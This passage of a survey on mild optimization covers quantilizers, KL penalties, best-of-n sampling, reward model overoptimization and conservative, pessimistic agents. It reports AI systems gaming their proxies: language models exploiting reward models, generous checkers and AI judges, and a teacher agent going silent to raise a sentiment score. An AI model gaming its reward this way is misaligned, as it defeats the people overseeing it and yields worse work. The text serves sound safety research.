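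Gillen accepts that quantilizers aren't always reflectively stable, and suggests adding an attainable-utility penalty for policies that gain much more power than one would expect of the quantilizer. A commenter on the post replied that quantilizing agents can in fact be stable, citing work by Alex Appel that was not yet public. (Recursive quantilization, which applies the rule to the agent's own thinking, is a separate proposal.)

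### Three experiments from 2019

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit.

| Task | Proxy | What the designer wants | Human recordings | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Position to the right | To finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Forward lean | To stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
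| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Score in the game | A high score without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

To build a quantilizer, Carey sorted the recordings by proxy score and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction. The reported fractions ranged from a half to a hundredth, with five training runs for each. Carey compared these networks with one that copied all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

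The quantilizers did better on the designer's measure than the maximizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than the plain imitator, but those with a larger q didn't. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

This is nearly the reverse of what the theory would suggest. A quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three tasks in which the hidden part can't be positive. Carey points out that the networks had only a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The amount of data may also have mattered, since one percent of the recordings is about 38 for Hopper but only about four for Video Pinball, which is very little to learn a game from.

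### Choosing q

Taylor's theorem converts q into a limit on hidden costs, but it doesn't determine how large a cost is acceptable, and the designers don't know the hidden costs. Gillen proposes setting q according to how well the proxy is known to work. Designers can estimate this by checking the proxy on ordinary cases they didn't use to train it. They can then use statistics to calculate a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on the proxy's average error in cases of that kind.

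The simplest version of the bound limits the average size of the score's error to k when plans come from the base distribution. An error's size can't be negative, so it can replace the hidden cost in Taylor's proof. The average error of a quantilizer's plans is therefore at most k/q, and their average true value is at least their average score minus k/q. For the painter, the guaranteed values would be as follows.

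| Agent | Guaranteed value if k = 0.005 | Guaranteed value if k = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 0.640 | 0.645 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | **0.930** | 0.980 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.490 | **0.989** |

With the less reliable proxy, the 0.1-quantilizer has the best guarantee of the three, while the more reliable proxy justifies selecting ten times as hard. Designers can therefore use evidence about the proxy to decide how strongly the system should optimize.

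This approach also avoids the problem with hidden benefits. It limits the average size of the errors, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out and make the proxy look better than it is.

Gillen's full proposal is more general. The agent has a probability distribution over many possible utility functions, and the bound limits how surprising the true one can be, given that distribution. The agent looks for the way of choosing actions that has the highest worst-case value across all utility functions consistent with the bound. In Gillen's small simulated examples, the answer is often exactly a quantilizer, but sometimes it leaves out the top of the ranking because the estimates there are too noisy. In the painter's case, that could mean excluding the self-copying paint entirely.

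The weakness of this approach is that the bound can be loose. In Gillen's example of handwritten digit recognition, theory guarantees an error rate below about 16%, while the actual rate is estimated at 1.8%. An agent that had to rely on such a loose bound would optimize much less than it safely could. Testing on held-out data can give tighter bounds, but getting k down to 0.00001 takes a lot of data, and people have to judge every case correctly. The bound also covers only cases like those in the test, so it has to be recalculated if the system moves to unfamiliar work.

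Gillen also proposes an answer to the problem of many choices, in which the agent settles on one distribution over complete plans and then draws the actions one at a time, taking into account those already drawn. This is like quantilizing each action separately if the actions affect the hidden cost independently, and like quantilizing the whole combination if they don't. But the agent would need to know the probability of each action given the earlier ones under the full distribution, and any approximation could bring back the share trader's problem of ordinary steps that add up to an extraordinary plan.

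According to *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), Goodhart's law wouldn't be a problem for an agent with correct beliefs about the quality of its proxy, because the agent could correct for the likely errors and maximize the corrected estimate. In some situations, however, the true value achieved is very sensitive to errors in the agent's initial beliefs. A quantilizer's guarantee doesn't require correct beliefs about where the proxy fails, which is a good reason to prefer a quantilizer when those beliefs are doubtful.

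### Quantilizers in modern systems

A quantilizer that ranks whole plans isn't practical for a system that learns by trial and error over thousands of steps. *Scalable Soft Optimization*, Kolb's project plan for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, describes a way to approximate one in deep reinforcement learning. The designers pick a target for the total reward, and the agent should then behave as the reference policy does in the runs where that policy reaches the target. If that happens in 5% of runs, the result is a 0.05-quantilizer. The simplest version takes a standard algorithm that already keeps the agent near a reference policy and caps the total reward at the target, so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding it.

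Chance complicates this, because the reference policy sometimes reaches a high target only by luck. For example, most people who suddenly come into ten million euros may have bought a lottery ticket, but buying one is still a bad plan. An agent that copied the actions from the lucky runs would tend to gamble. The algorithm that Kolb starts from corrects for this, but the capped version would ideally include further adjustments. Kolb planned to test the method in environments with deliberate loopholes.

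Quantilizers remain a standard example of limited optimization, and Marklund and colleagues cite Taylor's paper among several that discuss limiting optimization as a remedy for flawed objectives. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, argues that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to improve safety enough to justify the significant loss in performance, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution in general.

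That is a judgment about how much performance quantilizing sacrifices, not an experimental result, and the loss will vary with the task. The painter loses almost nothing because people already know good ways to paint a car. An agent asked to do something that hardly anyone could do would lose a great deal, unless its designers chose a very small q and accepted the weaker guarantee. Gillen concedes that people will be tempted to bypass a limit on capability, and q, a single number that trades safety for performance, is easy to change.

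## Do the limits used on language models make their optimization mild?

Developers of language models already limit optimization in three ways. They penalize a model for drifting from its starting point, end training while the score is still rising, or have the model choose the best of a small number of answers. Choosing the best of a few answers works much like quantilizing and has the same cap on harm. A drift penalty or an early stop limits only how much the model changes overall, so a rare and harmful answer can still become thousands of times more likely.

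### Training against a reward model

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on examples of good answers. To improve it further, they need a score for each new answer, but people can't score millions of them. So the developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score the preferred answers higher. The language model then answers new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes its high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

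The reward model is a proxy. It was trained on a limited number of comparisons, mostly between answers typical of the starting model, so its scores for unusual answers may be badly wrong.

A KL penalty lowers the reward more the further the model drifts from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before the reinforcement learning. Early stopping ends training while the reward model's scores are still rising. Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The model writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Keeping n small limits the optimization.

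### What a KL penalty limits

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reference model gives answer y with probability Q(y) and the trained model gives it with probability P(y), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over all answers y.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 99% of the time and a flattering answer 1% of the time, and training makes the two equally likely. The honest answer contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), or −0.34, and the flattering answer contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), or 1.96. The model has drifted by about 1.61 nats. A model that always flatters would have drifted by 4.61 nats.

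With a penalty of weight β, training aims for the highest value of the average reward minus β times the divergence. The best possible policy, meaning the best rule for how often to give each answer, is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the reference probability and R(y) is the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation, which sets the derivative of the penalized objective to zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

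This looks like a smoother version of a quantilizer, but it depends on the size of the scores, whereas a quantilizer uses only their order. The human painter's five plans illustrate the difference when the penalty weight is 0.1 and the proxy overrates the self-copying paint by different amounts.

| Proxy's score for the self-copying paint | KL-penalized agent releases it | 0.1-quantilizer releases it |
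|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.0003% of the time | 0.001% of the time |
| 2 | 6% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.001% |

The penalized agent is the safer of the two as long as all the scores lie between 0 and 1, but a single inflated score is enough to make it release the paint nearly every time.

The penalty also averages over answers, so a large change in the probability of a rare answer adds little to it. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% makes it 10,000 times as likely but adds only 0.08 nats, a twentieth of the drift in the flattery example. A 0.01-quantilizer can drift by as much as 4.61 nats, but it never makes any action more than 100 times as likely. It could therefore raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000, while an agent limited only to a KL divergence of 4.61 nats could raise it to about 38%. If the disaster's initial probability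 were a thousand times lower, the quantilizer's limit would also fall a thousandfold, to one in 10 million, but the agent could still raise the chance to about 25%.

### Best-of-n sampling as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling can return a particular answer only if the reference model writes it in at least one of n attempts. The chance of this is at most n times the probability of writing it in a single attempt. Best-of-n sampling therefore can't make any answer more than n times as likely, and a quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap. The expected hidden harm is at most n times the reference model's, however inaccurate the reward model is.

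Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the exact curve for best-of-n sampling, which multiplies an answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. This factor reaches n only at u = 1.

Best-of-n chooses lower-ranked answers on average than a quantilizer with the same guarantee. The best of 100 answers lies on average at the 99th percentile of the proxy ranking, while a 0.01-quantilizer's choice lies at the 99.5th. This fits Taylor's proof that no rule with the same guarantee can score higher than a quantilizer. But best-of-n is far easier to run, because it doesn't require ranking all possible answers or knowing their probabilities.

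As with a quantilizer, the cap gives little protection if the reference model often produces harmful answers, and it applies to only one selection at a time.

### What happens as the pressure rises

Overoptimization occurs when raising the proxy score further lowers the true value of the result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments was too expensive. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

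The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (β here is not the penalty weight). By the first formula the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears completely at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

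The KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score for a given amount of drift, but it didn't improve the gold score, which depended only on the drift. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

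A few later methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the stand-in for true quality and found that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

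The decline also happens outside language models. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tried many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain the fall geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the point hits a face, it has to turn and slide along that face, and after enough turns it may be moving in a direction that lowers the true reward.

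Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. One half of the argument is that a policy within K nats of a reference that knows nothing about the rewards can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations of true reward. The other half is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. Whichever resource runs out first sets the limit.

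The experiments behind this rule are a larger version of Gao and colleagues'. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the reward models that learn from it have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain when the labels were exact, and about 95% or 96% when random noise had reversed a third of them. But ln M fits about equally well for the smallest reward model, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its flatness.

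The flatness matters most for mildness. If data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats of extra drift. In the mathematical model, a larger budget adds no gain but does no harm, provided the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data. Trained reward models aren't the best possible estimates, which may be why their curves turn down instead of leveling off.

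### Finding the place to stop

A developer who uses best-of-n sampling and can measure true quality on a sample of answers can roughly predict the safe stopping point, despite the doubts of Maier and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the average true value can change direction at most once, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

Suppose an answer's true value equals its proxy rank, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The average true value of the chosen answer is then n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1).

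| n | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

The system does best at n = 4. By n = 50 it does far worse than if it had returned its first answer, so even an n that seems small can be much too high.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a remedy called HedgeTune, which uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which a little more selection would no longer help. It can tune either n or a softer rule that picks among the n answers at random, giving more weight to those with higher scores. In a simulation with 60,000 answers where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%, the tuned soft rule earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues used 44-million-parameter reward models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, to rank 12,600 answers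 to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the setting with the highest true reward in the cases where overoptimization occurred, but when the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

HedgeTune needs true scores, at least once, for answers like those the system will produce. A slower, better judge can often provide these scores for a chatbot's answers. HedgeTune has no true scores to tune against when a plan's effects take years to appear or when no available judge can assess the plan.

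To use Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule, designers need only an upper limit on the angle between the direction of the proxy and that of the true reward. If the angle is at most 20 degrees, no step within 70 degrees of the proxy's direction can reduce the true reward, and training stops when the next step would fall outside that range. The rule provably avoids the decline in true reward, but it sometimes stops training while the true reward is still rising. Bounding the angle is also hard when nobody can write down the true reward.

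Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits about people's preferences the designers can convey, there is a proxy and a positive amount of optimization pressure that make an agent do better than it would if it knew nothing about its environment or its objective. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". In their setup, the agent maximizes the proxy with a KL penalty for straying from a uniform choice among the policies that are best from that position of ignorance.

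The theorem's one condition is that there is some chance the blind policies differ in true value in the agent's actual environment. If they were all equally good there, slight pressure couldn't improve the result. The first small amount of pressure improves the result in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true value across those policies, so a weak positive relationship is enough at first. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and a suitable amount of pressure exist. Designers can't use it to determine whether their own proxy is suitable or how much pressure to apply.

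### Rare answers with enormous scores

The self-copying paint with a score of 3 is a small example of a general weakness. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

Suppose the chance of an answer scoring above t is 1/t³. The chance of scoring above a million is then 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to its average reward, because 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10. It drifts about 0.0003 nats from the reference model. If the huge scores come from errors in the reward model, the true value hardly changes, since 99,999 of every 100,000 answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" means that all the benefit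 of training is lost, though the answers needn't be worse than the reference model's.

Loosening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit if the error has light tails and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit. Much the same happens when an agent selects the options with the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues therefore tested the tails of real reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat had a distribution close to a bell curve. The researchers also searched for sequences of tokens (word fragments) with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would drift more than 13 nats from Llama to gain about 0.02 points. The search found no way to gain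 a large reward with little drift, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

But reward models with light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline happens because the errors aren't independent of the true value. In their example, the true value follows a bell curve. The proxy is exactly right about answers far from average, but it greatly overrates some answers near the middle and greatly underrates others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest proxy scores go to overrated mediocre answers, so strong selection brings the true value back to average.

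The policies in the theorem are also only one family among many that score well, and training may never find them. A bounded reward rules them out, just as scores between 0 and 1 kept the penalized painter safe. But a bounded reward can misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Staying close to an imperfect imitation

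A KL penalty keeps a model near its reference model, but developers ultimately trust the people whose behavior the reference model learned. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent close to the reference model can still have a large KL divergence from those people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 0.1% because its training data can't rule it out. An agent that copies the reference model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from that model and an infinite one from the people.

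A careful imitator can't rule out unusual human behavior, especially in situations unlike any in its data, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behavior and favors the simple ones. One of those explanations is that people behave normally until some new event happens and then start to maximize the agent's reward. Nothing in the data contradicts it, because the event has never happened. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy. The switch adds a one-time amount to its KL divergence from the imitator, which depends on how simple the event and the objective are to describe.

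More human data barely helps, because the penalty depends on the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, not directly on the amount of data. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly as data is added.

Another experiment tested for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral's own behavior was limited to a total of 10 or 20 nats over the conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the scoring program rated as neutral and gave half the maximum score. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue once it had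 started. With 10 nats, the agent went silent only part of the time.

When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it chose the reference model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and over the 10-nat agent's in 85%. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to settle on a behavior that the reference model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers answers students with repeated silence, so the agent probably did not behave like a human teacher even though it stayed close to the model.

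The result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and the experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent did exploit a simple pattern that its reference model couldn't rule out. But in the theory, the pattern is simple because it maximizes reward, while silence is simple for other reasons. The theory's ideal imitator is also far from any real network. A more practical lesson for developers is that low average drift per token can hide a permanent change in behavior. In longer conversations with the same total drift budget, silence was at least as frequent as in shorter ones, even though the average drift per token was lower.

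As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that gives each action the *lowest* probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If even one plausible model gives zero probability to a teacher staying silent, the agent can't stay silent either. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, an agent that stays within a given KL budget of this policy also stays within the same budget of the real person. The policy's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large model.

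### Replacing KL with a stricter measure

KL divergence only lightly penalizes a model for making rare answers much more likely, so developers could measure drift differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* for the chi-squared divergence (χ²). It equals the average ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over the trained model's answers, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the same ratios, so large ratios count for much less.

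In two earlier examples, the change with the larger KL divergence has the smaller χ². Making the flattering answer as likely as the honest one gives a KL divergence of 1.61 and a χ² of about 24, while raising a one-in-a-million answer to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 but a χ² of about 100. A 0.01-quantilizer's χ² never exceeds 99. An agent limited only to a χ² of 99 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 1%, which is much lower than the 38% possible under the matching KL budget but still 100 times the quantilizer's limit.

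Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward in the situations a trusted base policy gets into. If the correlation is r, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where each gain is relative to the base policy and in units of the corresponding reward's standard deviation. With r = 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. The better the correlation, the less restraint the agent needs.

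They also recommend measuring drift in the situations an agent reaches, not just in its actions. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two measures are the same.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher numbers better.

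| Task | Base policy | No limit | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes (gridworld) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

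Training without any limit was disastrous in every case. In the traffic simulation, for instance, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which raised the average speed on the highway and left other drivers stuck. Most of the advantage over the usual penalty seems to come from comparing situations as well as actions, since KL on both also did well in traffic control and insulin dosing (−1.25 and −48.9). For the language model, the difference between χ² and KL was smaller than the variation between runs with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method at the penalty weight that gave the best true reward, so developers without access to the true reward would have to find the weight some other way.

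### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained models with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the answer, such as mathematics and code. GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, originally included a KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that more recent work sometimes omits it, including the work on the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Omitting the penalty makes sense if the checker is reliable, because the penalty then mostly holds back useful learning.

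The checker isn't always reliable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports on a task in which models explain the decisions of a rule-based program, so the true reward of every answer is known exactly. The experimenters made seven flawed checkers, each with a fault at one stage of the scoring. In every repeated run, training against one that was too generous led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and a second generous checker reduced true reward even more. The results cover models with 4 billion parameters and one training recipe.

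Restoring the penalty may not fix this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to score well with an AI judge on tasks that no program can check, by default with no KL penalty. Scores from a stronger judge showed that the model learned to exploit the first one. The researchers then tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the model exploited the judge to a similar degree at every weight. That agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding but conflicts with the large benefit in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. With the larger weights, the Llama model still earned high scores from the judge it was exploiting, so the penalty can't have constrained it much.

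*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty, whatever its weight, limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. If a checker accepts both a correct proof and a flawed one, and the reference model is equally likely to write either, moving toward the flawed proof incurs the same penalty as moving toward the correct one.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes penalizing how sharply the expected reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters. The rationale is that a proxy may be more accurate where the reward is flat than on a narrow peak. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the mathematical link between flatness and accuracy depends on extra assumptions, including continuous actions. The proof therefore doesn't directly apply to language models, which choose among discrete tokens.

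## Can an agent be made to keep to what is familiar?

Limiting how hard an agent searches doesn't help if the first plan it considers is drastic, such as releasing paint that copies itself. A conservative agent keeps to goals and methods similar to ones people have already shown it, so it rejects the paint even if it thinks of it first. Theorists have designed an idealized agent that provably behaves roughly like this, and a simple version of the idea helps language models choose among a few hundred answers. Its main weakness is the measure of familiarity, because a strong search can exploit mistakes in that measure just as it exploits mistakes in an objective.

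### Concepts drawn narrowly

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it while 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers.

| Rule | Is it simple? | How many numbers it admits |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | 9 |
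| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Slightly less | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | 4 |

A conservative concept is a rule that fits the examples, is fairly simple and includes as few things as possible, like the two rules in the middle of the table. Learning systems tend to learn the simplest rule instead. "All odd numbers" may work well for sorting ordinary numbers, but a maximizer looking for the largest number that fits the rule will pick one far larger than any in the examples.

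Conservative concepts are one of the eight topics in the 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues, who imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system can't copy any of those exactly, so it would conclude that it can't make a screwdriver at all. The designers want a rule in between, which would lead the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

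Such a rule would also spare designers from listing every danger. Suppose they want a burrito that is safe to eat. With ordinary learning, they might have to include separate bad examples of burritos laced with botulinum toxin, ricin and radioactive iodine. A conservative concept excludes all of these because none of the good burritos contained them. The concept has to describe the burrito itself rather than its image, since a poisoned burrito can look like a safe one.

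A conservative planner also prefers familiar methods. To make a burrito, it buys ingredients and cooks them, even if it could build nanomachines that assemble one from atoms. Suppose a loophole in the car painter's impact measure allowed the agent to turn all reachable matter into pink cars. Some steps of that plan, such as taking stars apart, would still be unlike anything people do to paint a car, so the agent could avoid them or flag them for the user to check. Flagging is useful when an unfamiliar method has fewer side effects than any familiar one.

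Familiar methods aren't always good ones. An example on Arbital is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. A conservative version wouldn't cover the planet in microscopic smiley faces, but it might give people heroin, which is an existing drug with a known effect.

### Why the obvious methods fell short

The obvious way to get a screwdriver is to train a classifier on the examples and then make the object it most confidently labels a screwdriver. But searching for the highest score tends to find adversarial examples, which are inputs that the classifier confidently gets wrong. Taylor and colleagues point out that the training data contains few objects this strange. Adding more of them with correct labels helps only partly, because people may not know how to label a very odd object, and the neural networks of the time still had other adversarial examples after such training. Inverse reinforcement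 learning, which infers an objective from examples of behavior, has much the same problem.

Another method trains two networks against each other. One makes objects, such as screwdrivers, and the other tries to distinguish them from real examples. But detecting small differences may be much easier for a system than avoiding them. If the first network doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the original handles, the second can reject every screwdriver it makes. The designers could require the first network to match only the important features, but the network that extracts those features may also have adversarial examples.

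Taylor and colleagues also suggested accepting only unambiguous cases. In the number game, 7 satisfies each of the first three rules, while 9 isn't prime and 21 is too large. A cautious learner that considered those three rules plausible would accept 7, and reject 9 and 21 or ask about them. But Taylor and colleagues weren't sure that "conservative concept" refers to a single natural idea.

Christiano (2016) doubted that the problem needed its own theory. He felt hopeless about the case where people just hope that an AI will generalize the word "burrito" as they intend. In the other case he considered, people have a process they could actually run, given enough time, to decide whether something is a burrito. An agent that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" then already has a reason to use it, because burritos that are sure to pass the check earn a high reward.

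### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Accepting only what every plausible rule accepts is a form of pessimism, in which an agent that is unsure of an option's value uses a low estimate. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies this to an agent's beliefs about the whole world. The agent starts with many models of how the world works and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it.

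1. It takes its most probable world-models, in order, until together they account for more than a set share of its belief, such as 95%.
2. It works out the expected reward of each policy under each of these models. The lowest result is the policy's pessimistic value.
3. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the best pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if that value is zero, the mentor chooses the next action. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

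Suppose the car painter gives 90% probability to a model in which a new paint is excellent, 6% to one in which it ruins the car, and 4% to others. The new paint is worth 0.99 if it is excellent and 0 if it ruins the car, while the usual paint is worth 0.97 under every model. A painter that is 80% pessimistic considers only the model in which the new paint is excellent, so it uses the new paint. One that is 95% pessimistic also has to consider the model in which the new paint ruins the car, so it values the new paint at 0 and uses the usual one.

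Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least about as much reward as the mentor's, and the chance that the agent asks for help falls toward zero. They give no upper bound on how long this takes.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, although its mentor might. The designers don't need to be able to describe or even recognize the event, but the agent's class of models must include one that detects it.

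The proof gives the true world-model a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. While the event hasn't happened, no observation can count against the twin without counting equally against the true model. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the twin in its set, any policy that would cause the event at the next step has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks another policy, or asks the mentor if every policy is worth zero. The resulting limit is

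chance that the agent causes the event first ≤ s / (c × w),

where s is the share of belief that the agent may ignore, w is the initial probability of the true world-model, and c is the twin's initial probability divided by the true model's.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1 in 100 and c is 1 in 1,000, s must be 1 in 10 million to get the chance down to 1%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise w, but even if w reaches one half, s can be at most 1 in 200,000. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. In practice, the agent can run only with very simple classes of models.

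A pessimistic agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

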